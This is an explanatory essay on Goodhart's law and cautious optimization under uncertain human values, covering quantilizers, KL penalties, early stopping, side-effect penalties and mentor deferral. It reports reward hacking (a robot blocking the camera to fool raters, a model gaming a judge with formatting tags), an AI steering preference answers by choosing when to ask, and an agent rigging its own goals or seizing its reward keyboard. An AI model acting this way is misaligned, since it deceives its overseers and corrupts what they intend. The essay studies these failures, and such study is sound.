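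The paper reports much better performance than earlier methods on data that support several interpretations. But its experiments use prediction tasks with correct labels, and its second stage assumes that a few more labels can identify the right interpretation. If Ana would accept both the weak-willed and over-dutiful models, her answers may not show which is right. An AI could then use the first stage to find where the models disagree and one of the cautious rules to decide how to act there. The method also needs examples of the new situations in advance, and a powerful search may find situations for which nobody collected examples.

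In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as a definition of it. This relies on the assumption, stated in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), that designers tend to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The robot uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to possible true rewards under which the designer's choice makes sense.

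In the main example, the training environments contain no lava. A reward that penalizes lava would therefore have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it, so the designer's choice of reward doesn't show which one they wanted. The robot treats both as possible and plans cautiously over many candidate rewards. In tests, this led it to avoid terrain it had not seen in training.

For example, suppose each step on dirt loses 1 point, and each step on lava loses 0, 1 or 50 points, depending on the candidate. A route with four steps on lava loses 0, 4 or 200 points, while a ten-step detour on dirt always loses 10. A robot that judges each route by its worst result under any candidate takes the detour.

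*Inverse Reward Design* succeeds where an ordinary ensemble may fail because its candidate rewards include every penalty for lava that the designer considered possible. Five trained networks might all score lava like dirt, and no rule for combining their scores could then show that it might be dangerous. But the designer must describe the world with lava as a separate feature. That is easy on a small map and much harder for written answers, where nobody has a complete list of the features that might matter. The method also assumes that one true reward exists, although someone who rejects that assumption could still use its cautious planning.

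### Disagreement between human raters

Human raters may provide more independent views than language models do. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, roughly twice the estimate for the nine language models. The estimate treats the raters as interchangeable, so the comparison is only rough.

Whether averaging away raters' disagreement is an improvement depends on why they disagree. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, every reversal was a mistake by definition, so averaging it away was an improvement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that real disagreement can come from ambiguous questions or different values. One of its examples is PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries, which found that preferences about AI behaviour vary with the person and the context. A majority vote can hide a minority's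 preferences, and the resulting labels used to train a reward model don't record the disagreement.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces an AI's reward where human ratings vary widely, which discourages the AI from pursuing contested outcomes. The variance alone can't show whether people misunderstood the question or wanted different things. The penalty is appropriate in both cases only if the AI has an uncontested alternative.

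Disagreement between people also differs from disagreement between models of one person. If Ana wants cake and her colleague wants salad, each may have a clear preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) comes closer to Steiner's problem by considering how one rater's judgments may change with working conditions. If a rater prefers short answers when tired and detailed ones when rested, someone must decide which ratings represent what the rater values. The paper also considers shifts that affect many raters together, in which case even agreement between people could reflect a shared error.

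### An experiment without a gold model

An experiment closer to Steiner's account would begin with several descriptions of the same people. Researchers could collect choices that people make in advance, choices they make on the spot and their later judgments of the results, then train reward models that interpret these data differently. For example, one model might treat choices made under temptation as mistakes, while another accepts them as they are. Researchers could adapt the method of Horter and colleagues, who trained models on the same ratings with different assumptions about when raters are reliable. Participants could reject any description of themselves that they found unacceptable.

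The researchers would next check that the remaining models mostly agree about ordinary cases. They would then optimize a language model against one reward model, or a combination of several, and see how the others rate the results as optimization pressure increases. They would use each reward model both as a target and to rate results obtained with other targets, so none would have the gold model's special role. To avoid needing a common scale, the researchers could record only whether each reward model rates the new answers above or below the original ones.

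Eisenstein and colleagues have already done part of this experiment. They selected answers with one reward model and compared the scores those answers received from models with the same pretraining and from models with different pretraining. But all those models were built to predict the same human preferences. The proposed experiment would use models based on different accounts of what those preferences mean.

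Such an experiment could test whether disagreement within the ensemble gives a useful warning. Researchers would exclude some acceptable models from the ensemble and look for answers that the ensemble rates highly but the excluded models rate below the original answers. If disagreement within the ensemble usually rises before such answers appear, an AI could use it to decide when to stop. If the ensemble's models still agree when the excluded models give these low ratings, the ensemble's models are too similar. The test would miss any error common to all the models, so the researchers would also need to show the results to the participants, whose reactions might have more than one interpretation.

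## Restricting the search to familiar options

Comparing the models in an ensemble doesn't reveal a mistake that they all share. Other remedies keep the AI among options that people already know instead of comparing models. Acceptable models are most likely to agree about those options.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner asks four questions about such proposals. Does the method respond to the broad range of things people value? Does it let people express meta-preferences? Is it cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar states? Does it avoid doing obviously bad things?

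### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an alternative to an AI that always takes the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the probability that a person would choose each option. It ranks the options by score, then draws at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, where common options remain more likely than rare ones.

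Suppose an AI chooses dinner with *q* set to 10%. The base distribution is how often the household's cook makes each dish, and the scores come from a faulty model that gives one strange meal a very high score.

| Dinner | Score | Cook's frequency | Quantilizer's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange meal | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Festive meal | 9 | 4.9% | 49% |
| Curry | 8 | 15% | 50% |
| Pasta | 7 | 60% | 0% |
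| Leftovers | 4 | 20% | 0% |

The strange and festive meals together make up 5% of the cook's dinners, so curry fills the other half of the top 10%. A maximizer would serve the strange meal every night, while the quantilizer serves it one night in a hundred, which is ten times as often as the cook does.

No option can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of option *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. An option that lies wholly inside the top fraction has *Q*(*a*) = *D*(*a*)/*q*, because dividing by *q* makes the probabilities add up to 1. An option on the edge gets less than this, and the others get nothing. Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that option *a* does, which can be any number from zero up. Multiplying both probabilities by *c*(*a*) and adding over all the options gives

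sum of *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × sum of *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. If a choice from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with *q* = 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance.

The proof works for any definition of harm. This matters for Steiner's account because the bound holds under every acceptable model at once, without a true utility function or a common scale. It requires a base distribution that causes little harm under each of those models.

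*New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. If no option may become more than 1/*q* times as likely, the highest expected score comes from raising the top options to that limit until their probabilities sum to 1. Best-of-*n* sampling has a similar bound, because an option can win only if it appears among the *n* draws, and the chance of that is at most *n* times its base probability. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, the same bound as for a quantilizer with *q* at 1%.

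The bound weakens quickly when an AI makes many choices. Each choice can make an option 1/*q* times as likely, so *N* choices can make a particular sequence (1/*q*)^*N* times as likely. With *q* at 1%, three choices can make a sequence a million times as likely, so a one-in-a-million disaster could become certain. If the harms of separate choices simply add up, the expected total grows by at most a factor of 1/*q*, but harm can also come from the pattern of choices. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, then runs the record as software after a million minutes. No single decision is more than twice as likely as under the coin toss, yet together the decisions could form a dangerous program. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the factor of 1/*q*, but one round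 of selection then has to cover every choice in the plan.

The right value of *q* depends on how much harm the base distribution's options do that the stated reward doesn't measure. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides what a designer wants into a stated reward and a hidden part that the designer left out. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, which lose at most *k* on the hidden part on average. If the hidden part can only make an option worse, the quantilizer's expected total, counting both parts, is at least its average stated reward minus *k*/*q*.

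For example, suppose stated rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and *k* is 0.05. The top fraction *q* then averages 10 − 5*q*. Copying the demonstrations (*q* = 100%) guarantees 4.95. Setting *q* to 10% guarantees 9, but setting it to 1% guarantees only 4.95, because the possible hidden loss has grown to 5.

This guarantee fails if the hidden part can also be enormously good. Some ordinary actions might then do great harm and others equally great good, so that their average looks harmless, and a quantilizer could select the harmful ones without the good ones. *When to use quantilization* describes this as the right assumption for a fully general, autonomous AI, whose actions may have complicated effects far into the future. Under that assumption, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

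Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. One task rewarded a car in a valley for how far right it was, and a maximizer parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the robot fell over. In a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts per task, and they beat the maximizers in all three. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at a *q* of 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball.

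These results fit Steiner's verdict that quantilizers avoid extreme errors but are not very good optimizers. A random choice from the top 20%, or even the top 1%, of what people would do is unlikely to solve a problem that people find hard. Of the four questions, a quantilizer does best on avoiding unfamiliar states. It also reflects values that nobody wrote down, to the extent that those values shape what people ordinarily do. It limits obvious harms but doesn't rule them out, since the base distribution may include some. People can express few meta-preferences through it, because they choose only a distribution and a number.

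### Stopping early

Developers can also stop a normal search before it goes too far. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. In a world with finitely many states and actions, they represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a flat-sided solid, and each reward function rises fastest in one direction. Training on a proxy moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side of the solid, then along that side in whatever direction still raises the proxy. After this turn, the true reward may fall even if it had been rising.

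Let θ be the largest angle the designers think possible between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the policy's current direction of movement. Some reward within θ of the proxy makes an angle of φ + θ with that movement. This reward starts to fall once φ + θ exceeds 90°, so training should stop at that point. If θ is 30°, training should stop when φ passes 60°, where the proxy is rising at half its fastest possible rate.

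In the simulated worlds, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of runs without the rule. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind and size of the world. The rule stops optimization as soon as any reward within θ would fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If the designers set θ too low, the rule may give no protection.

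Without a true reward, θ could be the widest angle between the model in use and any other acceptable model. The models would not need a common scale, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change its direction. But someone would have to find the other models first, and the appeal of staying with familiar options was that it avoided that work.

For language models, developers can instead watch a separate measure of quality. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a training run when its score on outside evaluations falls twice in a row, and keeping the best saved version. In simulation, this rule caught 99.3% of the runs that went bad and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones, compared with 64.5% when every run was stopped at a fixed point. But the researchers built the rise and fall in scores into the simulated runs, so the test shows that the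 rule can recognize a decline of the expected shape and provides little evidence about how real training behaves.

Some evidence also comes from real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the reward without improving quality, to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter language model. GPT-4 judged the resulting model to be better than one trained with a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

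### Charging for distance

The most common safeguard of this kind is a penalty for moving away from a base model. Developers subtract β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the base model from the expected reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, an answer that the trained model gives 100 times as often as the base model has its reward reduced by β × log 100, or about 4.6β.

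Like a quantilizer, this KL penalty starts from a trusted distribution, but a high enough score can outweigh the penalty. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose β is 1 and an answer with a one-in-a-million base probability scores 20 points above all the others. The trained model would give that answer about 99.8% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% would give it at most once in 10,000 draws, however high its score. Heavy-tailed errors make such scores more likely.

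Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested the penalty on school mathematics problems. They trained two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The training scores came either from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format or from another language model that was given the correct answer.

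| Percentage of problems solved | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | AI judge, 0.5B | AI judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With an AI judge and no penalty, the larger model ended up far worse than it began. The KL penalty prevented this, but with the fixed rule it lowered the smaller model's result by about eight percentage points.

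Gradient regularization did better in all four cases. It penalizes settings of the model's parameters where a small change would sharply change the expected reward. The reasoning is that real quality usually changes smoothly, so a narrow peak in the score is probably a mistake. This would penalize the thin spike that Cross and colleagues built, but not a broad error, such as generally higher scores for answers in list form. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method might favour broad, incorrect peaks, though they didn't see this happen.

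Several recent large training projects have dropped the KL penalty where a fixed rule can check the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a faulty proxy can do but does not repair the proxy.

Early stopping and KL penalties both handle unfamiliar states, the subject of Steiner's third question, reasonably well. Neither leaves much room for people's meta-preferences, since people can adjust little more than a stopping threshold or the weight of the penalty. Most of the sensitivity to other values comes from the initial model, which also passes on any bad behavior it already has.

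### Limiting side effects

A different approach measures how much an action changes the world. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed attainable utility preservation, which protects an AI's ability to pursue many different goals. The AI has a list of test goals besides its task. For each action, it estimates how well it could pursue every test goal after taking the action and how well it could after doing nothing. It then receives a penalty proportional to the average difference between the two estimates.

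Suppose knocking down a wall would shorten a robot's route but change its ability to pursue three test goals from 5 each to 1, 5 and 8. The differences are 4, 0 and 3, so the penalty is their average, about 2.3, times a weight the designers chose. Gains count as well as losses, which discourages the robot from gathering power that its task doesn't require. The test goals don't have to match anything people value, because an action that wrecks the surroundings or seizes resources changes the robot's ability to pursue many different goals.

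Steiner thinks such limits help an AI avoid unfamiliar states but do little about harms in familiar ones. For example, cheating one customer in an ordinary sale might hardly affect what an AI can do later. Designers could use a separate method to prevent such harms, but Steiner doubts that meta-preferences can be divided up this way, because people may have preferences about how the whole AI works. People can easily understand and adjust the settings of a side-effect limit, but no setting will help if the people affected object to its whole way of measuring change.

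### Imitating human reasoning

An AI could also reason as people do, but faster and for longer. This would require copying patterns of thought, not just actions, and Steiner admits that nobody knows how to do this properly. If it worked, Steiner thinks it would do well on the four questions. Human reasoning draws on a wide range of values, so a good imitation would bring human judgement to extreme proposals and include some of the ways people reflect on their own preferences. Steiner expects it to avoid most obvious harms better than humans do, but says this is "not a ringing endorsement".

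*When to use quantilization* suggests that imitation can basically produce only a faster thinker, not a better one. To get more than human ability, designers could combine many imitated thinkers into a larger system, but Steiner worries that such a system might stop reflecting the values of its human-like parts. They could also try to improve the reasoning itself, but they would have to decide what counts as better reasoning. For Ana, that might mean deciding whether to trust what she thinks on Sundays or at lunch, so the choice again depends on her meta-preferences.

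### Paying for careful checks

People can also check an AI's work so thoroughly that faking a good result is harder for it than producing one. This works while they understand what the AI is doing but can fail badly otherwise. In one experiment, people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, and it fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. Tools that reveal an AI's internal reasoning might help, but they have to present that reasoning in terms people find useful. Steiner points out that learning how people want things explained raises many of the same problems as value learning.

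Checkers can give feedback on almost anything they care about, so this method can cover a broad range of values. People who only rate finished plans may give the AI less information. Checkers will usually object if a plan makes the world strange, but some plans might also disable the reactions that would make them object. Steiner is unsure about meta-preferences. Direct feedback could teach an AI to interpret people sensibly without anyone spelling out how, or the AI might never learn the kind of reasoning people want from it.

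Developers have begun to automate some of this checking. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. Training on a reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside tests. In their method, a second language model regularly reads samples of the answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge applies those penalties to every answer. This allowed longer training and gave better results, even when the reward model had already been retrained on the habits the researchers found. The method can't remove a bad habit that the second model also rates highly.

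### Turner's objection

Turner has also questioned why an AI would need such restraints. In an August 2022 essay, Turner considers the claim that a powerful optimizer with slightly wrong values will destroy everything people care about. Turner's brother cares about Turner imperfectly, as humans do, so the claim implies that he would bring about a terrible future for Turner if he became vastly more intelligent. Turner finds this implausible and concludes that the argument proves too much.

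Turner illustrates the supposed danger with a raffle. One prize is a book worth 10, which the winner can judge to within about 1 point. The others are widgets worth 1, which the winner can judge only to within about 4. With ten widgets, the highest-rated widget is typically rated about 7, and the winner takes the book. With 1,000 widgets, it is rated about 14, so the winner probably takes a widget. Turner accepts this arithmetic, but an agent that knows such a search tends to pick options it has overrated has good reason not to search that way. Someone who cares about a brother, for example, doesn't rate a trillion plans for his life and carry out the highest-rated one.

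One reply is that training may find ways to exploit a judge even if the agent doesn't search for them. In the experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, the language model began to fill its answers with extra brackets and formatting tags, which led the judge to score them too highly. The model need not have been looking for such a trick, because training strengthened whatever happened to score well. Turner could answer that the judge's scores were never the model's own values, and the example doesn't refute the objection about an agent's own evaluations. But it does show why developers would still need early stopping or penalties during training even if Turner is right.

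A second reply, which Turner attributes to an imagined Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that people don't search hard enough to find the worst errors, and that evolution built them to care about their relatives. Turner responds that evolution explains where this care came from, but not how it survives in a modern world so different from the one it evolved in. This is a fair objection to the claim that only perfect values are safe. But it doesn't tell developers how to produce the same kind of care in an AI, and one brother's good intentions are weak evidence about a much more capable mind.

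Even an agent with good intentions may make these mistakes. If its problem is hard, it still has to compare many plans, as in the raffle. It can discount ratings it knows are unreliable, like those of the widgets, but it can't correct for errors it has no reason to suspect. An agent that took this seriously might choose to search less hard or to prefer familiar plans, which are much the same limits that designers would impose on a quantilizer.

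Steiner's position is closer to Turner's than this dispute suggests. In the discussion under *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner wouldn't trust a personal judgement of situations chosen to mislead it, but would trust a well-built AI to look at them "and then not go there". Both therefore want an AI that avoids such situations because of the values it has learned. Until developers can check that an AI has learned these values, they have a reason to also keep the external limits.

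## What caution costs in capability

An AI that avoids every plan on which acceptable models disagree gives up whatever good those plans would have done. The loss depends on how correlated the models' ratings are. Suppose each of ten acceptable models rates 20% of an AI's options as good, and the AI may choose only an option that all ten rate as good. If the models always agree, 20% of the options remain, but if their ratings are independent, only 0.2^10 of them do, or about one in ten million.

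The models may also share a standard but make mistakes independently. Suppose a fifth of all options meet the standard, and each model approves 90% of those and 2.5% of the rest, so each again approves 20% overall. About 7% of the options then get approval from all ten models, and almost all of these meet the standard.

The last column of the table shows how much this reduces the performance of an AI that compares a million options. The calculation assumes that performance on the AI's task is normally distributed and unrelated to the models' approval. Without any restriction, the best option would on average be 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

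| The ten models' verdicts | Options all ten approve | Best approved option, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 20% | 4.5 |
| Shared standard, separate mistakes | 7% | 4.3 |
| Independent | 0.00001% | Usually none |

Caution reduces capability only slightly when it leaves plenty of options, because a large search still finds an excellent one among them. The loss becomes very large when almost no options remain. The table underestimates this loss if the best-performing options are also the strangest, since the models probably disagree most about those.

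Disagreement among the models provides the protection but also reduces performance. If all ten always agree, consulting the other nine doesn't reduce performance, but it also catches nothing that the first one missed. An independent model is useful because it rejects four-fifths of the options that the others accept, but ten such models leave very few options. An eleventh independent model would still reject four-fifths of those.

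Requiring only eight approvals out of ten helps most when the models share a standard, which is where the problem is mildest. The approved share then rises from 7% to almost 19%, but with independent verdicts it rises only to about one in 13,000. The looser rule also lets the AI override two objections, one of which could come from the only model that includes the person's nut allergy.

### When every option is new

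Models of a person mostly agree about familiar options. Suppose 90% of an AI's options are familiar, and ten models always agree about those but judge the rest independently. If they approve a fifth of the familiar options, then all ten approve about 18% of the total, nearly all of it familiar. Restricting an AI to these options would hardly affect routine work, but an AI asked to invent something may have no familiar options at all.

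A commenter on Steiner's post *Goodhart: Endgame* wrote that "sometimes every option is out-of-distribution", meaning unlike anything the AI learned from. The commenter agreed with Steiner about situations that someone has chosen to mislead the AI, but pointed out that the future differs from the past anyway, especially if people want AI to develop new technologies. Steiner concedes in the post that avoiding large effects can be a "heavy cost" for anyone with ambitious plans.

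This can block progress, as in the case of the woman who lights a cigarette. In one model she wants to be free of her craving, and in another she enjoys smoking and regrets only the damage to her health. An AI could develop a harmless cigarette, which would be good for her under the second model but bad under the first, because it would keep her dependent. It could also develop a drug that removes the craving. That would give her what she wants in the first model, but in the second it would end a pleasure. An AI that acts only when the result is good under both models offers her neither, and she goes on smoking ordinary cigarettes.

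Models of a person don't always disagree about new options. Every acceptable model would presumably rate a safe cure for lung cancer as good, although nobody has one. The objection that caution rules out new options therefore applies most strongly to methods that treat unfamiliarity as a warning, such as a quantilizer, which draws only on what people already do. Comparing models can let an AI do something new if they all rate it as good.

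Big inventions have many consequences, and the AI needs the models to agree about all of them. If a plan has 1,000 foreseeable consequences, and the models have an independent 1% chance of disagreeing about each, only about one such plan in 23,000 avoids any disagreement. An AI could ignore minor disagreements, but it would then need a way to decide which ones are minor.

### Unanimity and the status quo

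*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies a unanimity rule for a person whose preferences change over time, partly because of the AI. It defines a policy as unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. The same definition works if the sets of preferences come from different models of one person.

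In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to show them, but if it did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want it always to show them. Showing him the theories is worse than doing nothing according to his present preferences, so doing nothing is the only policy that passes the test.

Most people would probably welcome that result, but as with Bewley's rule, it depends on the default. Suppose Bob's feed contains conspiracy theories by default. Removing them is worse than doing nothing according to the conspiracy theorist's preferences, so the AI has to leave them in place, even though Bob's two sets of preferences are the same as before.

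Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI that can influence people's preferences. They found that each one either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. They acknowledge that in many settings doing nothing may be the only unambiguously desirable policy, and suggest designers then ask whether to build the system at all. They remain hopeful because people help one another acceptably without a general answer to such questions.

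Someone also has to define "doing nothing". Researchers who penalize an AI for side effects face the same problem, because they need a baseline to measure those effects against. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) examines three baselines, and each has a flaw.

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | The AI reverses changes that other people make |
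| The world as it would be if the AI had never acted | The AI undoes its own work |
| The world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action | The AI has no reason to clean up after itself |

*Low impact agency* (2023) explains the first flaw. Other people and natural processes keep changing the world, so an AI that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to undo those changes. The standard example of the second flaw is a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot puts it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

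*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an example of the third flaw. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. If the penalty counts future effects, the robot receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel that penalty, so the robot may leave it open.

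Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an AI is driving a car on a motorway and stops steering, the car will probably crash. A unanimity rule that treats not steering as the default offers little protection, because a plan passes if it is no worse than a crash under each model.

Lindner and colleagues add that almost any action has large effects in a world where small disturbances grow, as they do in the weather. A strong penalty on such effects then stops the AI from acting at all, while a weak one may fail to prevent real harm. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes better at predicting detailed consequences, so this kind of caution can limit a capable AI more than a simple one.

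### What might lie where the models disagree

Steiner claims that there is no "indescribable heavenworld", meaning a world that would be wonderful even though people still found it bad after examining it closely, thinking it over and using tools they could understand. If that is right, an AI does not give up any such world by avoiding the strange states where models disagree, which suggests that people lose less through caution than these examples imply.

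The idea reverses an earlier argument. Armstrong (2019), in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, asked whether a world could violate our values in a way that nobody could explain to us. Our values come from us, through some procedure that extracts, reconciles or extends them. So although the details might well be too complicated to explain, a trustworthy AI could at least say which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value. Armstrong concluded that if even this were impossible, it would be hard to see how the world violated our values at all. If there are several plausible ways to formalize our values, the AI could say which of them make the world a hell.

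That last step also limits what Steiner's claim can show. People can usually describe a disputed future, and some acceptable models may rate it very highly for reasons people can understand. For example, the technicians could scan someone's brain and run a copy, destroying the original. One model might rate the present at 5 and life as a copy at 9, while another rates them at 5 and 0. Refusing the scan would then lose 4 points under the first model and save 5 under the second. If no fact makes the second model correct, there is no factual basis for dismissing the loss under the first. Caution produces a separate gain or loss under each model, and combining them requires an aggregation rule.

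Past moral change also involved questions on which models of a person would have disagreed. Imagine an AI in the 1780s that modelled an English merchant who profited from slavery but sincerely believed that all people were equal before God. A model based mainly on his business would have rated abolition as bad, and one based mainly on his religion would have rated it as good. If the AI had needed both models to agree before acting, it would have done nothing for abolition.

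Campaigners for abolition described its benefits at the time, so it was not an indescribable heaven and doesn't refute Steiner. It does show that avoiding disputed changes can mean giving up something very valuable. But people also once defended compulsory sterilization as moral progress, and a rule that blocked every disputed change would have blocked that too. An AI that only declines to help with disputed changes leaves people free to make them, whereas one that tried to keep the world in its starting state would resist them.

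### Asking for advice

An AI can ask the person about a disputed option instead of giving it up. If the answer leads the AI to discard or revise some models, the ones it keeps may agree in situations where the models used to disagree, which would widen the domain of validity.

Armstrong gives an example of a decision that calls for this. Developers train an AI chief executive to raise a company's share price, using examples of good and bad business decisions. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the shareholders' meeting. The government bans the bears and the company closes. As the AI planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only bears in existence, which bring them prestige, listen to them and skilfully manage their online accounts.

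Armstrong designed the story to be neither clearly good nor clearly disastrous, and expects most people to want more information before judging it. Comparing the benefits of the bears with the lost share value is fairly ordinary, but whether it is right to create the bears is a new question. The answer may depend on whether someone first thinks of pets, servants or experiments on human tissue. Armstrong thinks people still tend to extend their values sensibly. For example, few would conclude that the AI should hack the display of share prices.

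An AI that refuses to make the bears still faces such questions. Armstrong imagines a very capable AI that sets up an ordinary company and foresees that one new employee will spend their salary on making the bears. The AI must decide whether avoiding that employee is worth the downside. If it can predict enough, it will find disputed side effects in almost every plan.

*Reward splintering for AI design* recommends that the AI ask the questions that best separate well-supported interpretations that are hard to satisfy together. This starts to fail once the AI can predict how the answer depends on how and when it asks. If Ana's AI asks her on a Sunday what she wants for lunch, she will say salad, and if it asks her at the counter, she will say cake. Both questions are honest, but an AI that finds cake easier to provide has a reason to ask at the counter, and it would then be choosing its own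 goal and getting Ana to approve it.

The post suggests giving the AI labelled examples of manipulative and fair questions. This works until the AI can get either answer from people by asking questions that count as fair. By then it may also be able to steer their answers about what counts as manipulation, and people can't teach it anything more. It has to extend their values using its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

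*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes the problem precise with the example of a child who can ask only one parent for career advice and will adopt whichever career that parent recommends. Becoming a banker would bring a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function, while becoming a doctor would bring only 1 under the doctor's. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on the child's beliefs about the parents.

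| The child's belief | Can the child steer the outcome? |
|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either career | No, because asking either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | Not on average, although the choice of parent may decide the result |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes, completely |

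In the first case, the paper calls the learning process uninfluenceable, because facts outside the child's control determine the reward function. In the second, the process is unriggable, meaning no choice changes the expected reward function. In the third, it is riggable. An agent with a riggable process may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is considering in order to push the result one way.

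Unriggable learning can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an AI will play at chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want its opponent to win. The AI is still equally likely to end up wanting either side to win, but it prefers to swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

An uninfluenceable learning process needs something in the world to settle what a person wants. If Steiner is right, nothing may settle what Ana wants for lunch. Armstrong and colleagues offer a counterfactual method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers could define Ana's preference as what she would have said if the AI had asked her in a way the designers fixed in advance. That would stop the AI from choosing the answer, but if the designers specified that it ask on Sunday evenings, they would in effect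 have chosen salad for her.

### Deferring to a mentor

An AI can also let someone else act when it is unsure. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent with a mentor, who could be a human. The agent assigns probabilities to many world-models. It selects the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95%, then finds the plan whose worst outcome across those models is best.

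To decide whether to follow that plan or defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates how well the modeled mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the plan's worst case by more than a random margin, or if every plan's worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the next action.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of deferring shrinks to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an unprecedented event by its own choice. For any such event, the agent's list includes a world-model that matches the true one until the event happens and then predicts no reward ever again. Observations made before the event can't favor the true model over this one. As long as this model remains in the set, every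 plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero.

The chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of that world-model. If that probability is 1% and β is 99.9%, the chance of failure is at most 10%. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The theorem's generality also limits what the agent can achieve, because it covers good unprecedented events as well as bad ones. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cure it, and the mentor would have to find the cure.

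The agent should at least match the mentor, and it can do better. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives ½. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, for an average reward of ¾, but the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that people often fail to use patterns that their own observations make 99% certain, so an agent that demands 99% certainty might still outperform them, but they have no general proof of this. Their performance guarantee holds only in the long run, and nobody can run the agent with a rich set of world-models.

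The theorems assume that one world-model is true, but the same caution could apply to values. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a sufficiently pessimistic agent would not take over the keyboard an operator uses to enter its reward, because the reward might really be the operator's satisfaction. As in the sensor example of Bengio and colleagues, one plausible theory is enough to rule out the action.

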